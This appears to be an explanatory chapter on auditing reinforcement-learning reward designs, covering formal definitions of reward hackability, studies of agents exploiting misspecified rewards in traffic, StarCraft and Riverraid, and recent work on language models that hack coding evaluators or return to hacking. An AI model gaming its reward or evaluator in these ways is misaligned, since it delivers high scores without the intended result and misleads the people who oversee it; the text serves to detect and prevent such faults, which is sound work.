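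For the tray robot, the obvious cheat is to sweep parts onto the floor. The auditor may have to add a pushing action to test it. If the cheat scores well, leaving out that action was preventing behavior that the reward should have discouraged.

### When two rewards disagree

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a precise test for such faults. Two rewards are hackable relative to a policy set if they rank some pair of policies in the set in opposite orders, with no tie under either reward. The same reversal defines an incentive distortion, and it can appear or disappear as the policy set changes.

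In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner, but the coded reward counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values these results at 1 and 2. The two reward functions are hackable because they rank these results in opposite orders. If the battery lasts for only one room, no such reversal is possible, and the faulty reward passes the test until someone fits a larger battery.

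In the checkpoint example, the bonus of 2 exactly reverses the true ranking of the shortcut, the single pass through the checkpoint and the endless loop. If the designer removes the loop, the pair is still hackable because the checkpoint route still scores higher than the shortcut, but an agent that maximises the bonus now loses 1.71 of true return instead of 9. The auditor should therefore calculate the worst loss as well as check for a reversal. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring reversals below some chosen difference in true return. With a threshold of 2, the bonus passes only if the loop is removed.

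"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two rewards rank policies differently and neither gives every policy the same return, some small change in these frequencies raises one return and lowers the other. An agent that can freely adjust its action probabilities can make that change. The result also holds when only nearly optimal policies are considered, or only policies that almost always pick the same action in a given state, because both sets still allow small changes in every direction.

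Even a smaller bonus can reverse the ranking of two policies. A bonus of 1 leaves the three behaviours in the right order, but it misranks the loop against a fourth policy, which takes the shortcut four times in ten and otherwise walks into a corner and stays there. The fourth policy's return is 3.6 with or without the bonus. The loop's true return is 0, but the bonus raises it to 4.74, so the loop ranks above the fourth policy.

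The shortcut is still the best policy, so this reversal would not harm an agent that learned well. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects more generally that hackability alone does not show whether the resulting policy is beneficial or harmful. Skalse and colleagues also accept that their definition may be too strict.

Unhackable proxies are less restricted when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any true reward, there is an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently and does not give them all the same return. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition that the policies' frequencies must not all lie on one line. The theorem therefore fails for two policies, because a proxy can only keep their order, make them tie or reverse them. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that some unhackable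 proxy exists. The designer's own proxy may still be hackable, as the bonus of 2 was with only three policies.

*Correlated Proxies* calls a proxy hackable if it correlates with the true reward under a base policy, but maximising it gives a lower true return than that policy has. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict. Suppose the base policy is the one with a return of 3.6. The bonus of 2 is hackable while the loop is available, because the loop's true return is 0. Without the loop, the agent takes the checkpoint route and gets 7.29, so the same bonus is not hackable.

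An audit can use the less strict definition to check whether training has made things worse than before, and the stricter one to identify reversals that a better learner might find. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must limit the available policies or the optimisation to prevent reward hacking, unless they give up optimising rewards. This supports using restrictions, but it also means that lifting one can expose a faulty reward.

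### Finer actions and lower true reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested what happens when agents with faulty rewards become more capable. They wrote nine such rewards for four simulated tasks: driving some of the cars in traffic, setting restrictions during an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained networks of very different sizes on these rewards and measured the true reward separately. The true reward fell as networks grew in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the agents' behaviour changed suddenly at a certain size.

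In one traffic task, a learned policy controlled cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted a short average journey time but used average speed as the proxy. Smaller networks let the cars merge, which slightly slowed the traffic already on the motorway. Larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp. Suppose ten cars on the motorway drive at 20 metres per second if an eleventh waits on the ramp, and all eleven drive at 17 if it merges. Stopping the eleventh car raises the average speed from 17 to 18.2, but that car never arrives.

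Pan and colleagues also varied how finely an agent could control a car while keeping the network's size fixed. They rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a number $\varepsilon$, so an output of 1.3 becomes 1.5 with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ but stays at 1.3 with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. As $\varepsilon$ decreased, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant and the true reward fell.

Someone who recorded only the proxy would have concluded that finer control made no difference. An engineer might choose coarse steps to speed up learning and never find out that those steps also kept the true reward from falling. Pan and colleagues tested this only on the traffic task and did not establish why finer control lowered the true reward.

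Better information had a similar effect in the epidemic task. When the simulation tested more people for infection, the agent's proxy reward did not clearly change, but the true reward, which also counted political cost, fell slightly. In Riverraid, longer training raised the true reward at first and then lowered it.

Greater capability did not always do harm. In another version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks usually flew better and passed more checkpoints, so both rewards rose. But some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start while the game continued.

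A high correlation between the two rewards did not guarantee safety either. The correlation was positive in most cases, including some in which the true reward fell. Pan and colleagues also tested detectors that compared a new policy's actions with those of a trusted one. On at least one task, each detector had less than a 60 per cent chance of giving a bad policy a higher alarm score than a good one, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

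### Restoring one freedom at a time

The auditor can run the same kind of experiment on a finished design. In each run, the auditor relaxes one assumption, retrains the agent and records the proxy and true rewards separately.

| Proxy reward | True reward | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The restriction was limiting performance |
| Rises or stays level | Falls | The restriction was hiding a fault in the reward |
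| Stays level | Stays level | The restriction makes little difference, or the agent has not used the new freedom |
| Falls | Falls | The agent has more to search through and needs more training |

Suppose the tray robot gets a pushing action. The camera's count rises from 50 parts an hour to 80, but the number reaching the box falls from 48 to 20. The engineer should change the reward to count parts in the box and train the robot again before deciding whether pushing is useful.

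Measuring the true reward may require people to check the results, and a small sample can mislead. A drop in success from 90 to 80 per cent is almost three times the typical chance variation if 200 attempts are checked per version, but smaller than the typical chance variation if only 20 are.

For action resolution, it is best to halve the step each time, because going from 0.4 to 0.2 keeps every old setting, whereas going from 0.4 to 0.3 removes some. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) proves that if one policy set contains another, the largest amount by which the proxy can overstate the true reward is at least as great in the larger set. A particular agent may not find the policy that produces this gap, so one good result after a restriction is lifted is weak evidence that the reward is sound.

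A tighter bound protects only against faults outside it. Wahi illustrates this with a calculation for five possible outputs, in which the starting policy has a true reward of 0.31. When the proxy overrated two rare, poor outputs, a restricted optimiser raised the true reward to 0.60 and a flexible one raised it to 0.40. When the proxy overrated the most common output, which had no true value, the restricted optimiser lowered the true reward to 0.04. An auditor should therefore also tighten the correction bound or raise the KL penalty, to see whether the fault remains close to the starting policy.

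Relaxing assumptions one at a time can miss an exploit that requires relaxing two at once. For example, the tray robot may be able to knock heavy parts onto the floor only if it has both a pushing action and more force. After testing each assumption separately, the auditor should relax several together in a simulator.

When comparing language-model agents, Wahi advises keeping their environment and available actions the same, or reporting any difference. If an agent gets a new prompt along with access to files that contain the answers, a higher score is little evidence that the prompt helped.

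### Rewards inside the components

Even when the task reward contains no knowledge of the solution, parts of the agent may have been trained on other rewards. The auditor should list every such pseudo-reward, including those used to train hand-made options, discovered skills and a network that classifies grasps as successful or failed.

To test a component trained on a pseudo-reward, the auditor freezes the rest of the system and retrains that component on the task's own reward. If the true return rises, the pseudo-reward was reducing performance. If training fails, the auditor can instead compare a few hand-written versions of the skill under both rewards. This comparison would have revealed the problem with the option that took a robot through mud to save time.

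### A wrong reward or a loose environment

When an agent cheats, the fault may lie in its reward or in what its environment lets it do. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to sort 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour. A flawed reward usually needs to be replaced, while an under-constrained environment needs a bug fixed or an explicit rule added.

Agents for StarCraft II exploited flaws in both the reward and the environment. One shaped reward gave them credit for damaging enemy units, some of which could regenerate their shields, so the agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again. In experiments without that reward, agents learned to run outside the area in which they controlled their units, where the game's built-in program took over and fought well for them. The designers fixed this by changing the boundary. Dharna and colleagues would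 have counted the problem as a flaw in the reward if the designers had added a penalty instead, so they accept that the line between the two kinds of flaw is fuzzy.

For this second kind of fault, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines the same reversal with a fixed reward and two versions of the environment, such as a simulator and the real world. Reversals can be larger in long tasks. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the simulator misplaces at most 0.1 per cent of the probability when predicting each next state. With a discount rate of 0.9, the paper's simple bound rules out reversals of more than about 0.1 in both environments, or 1 per cent of the highest possible return. With a discount rate of 0.99, the limit is about 10, or 10 per cent. A restriction that passes a short simulated test may therefore need testing again at full length.

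Removing a restriction can also expose a goal that the designer never wrote down. Simulated walking robots usually have to restart when their bodies drop below a certain height. Dharna and colleagues describe researchers who removed this rule while searching for varied ways to move. The robot fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, its feet almost never touching the ground. This is a new solution if the designer only wants the robot to move, but if it is meant to walk upright, the height rule was part of the goal.

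### Faults that appear later

An audit can find no problem only because the agent is not yet able to exploit the reward. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that, in one coding environment, visible hacking appeared only in language models large enough to show measurable signs of reasoning about the evaluator. This threshold may be different or absent in other environments.

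A model can also return to cheating without any change in its size or tools. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), language models solved problems legitimately for a while, then went back to hacking when honest solutions earned too little. Limiting how many correct answers could count in each update made them go back sooner. With easier problems, one model kept solving them honestly, but another, which solved fewer correctly, still went back to hacking.

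The auditor should test on harder tasks and, where possible, with a more capable model than the one in use. If a restriction is hiding a wrong reward, the engineer should repair the reward before lifting the restriction. If the reward can't be repaired, the engineer should keep the restriction and record the exploit it blocks, so that nobody later removes it as an outdated training aid.
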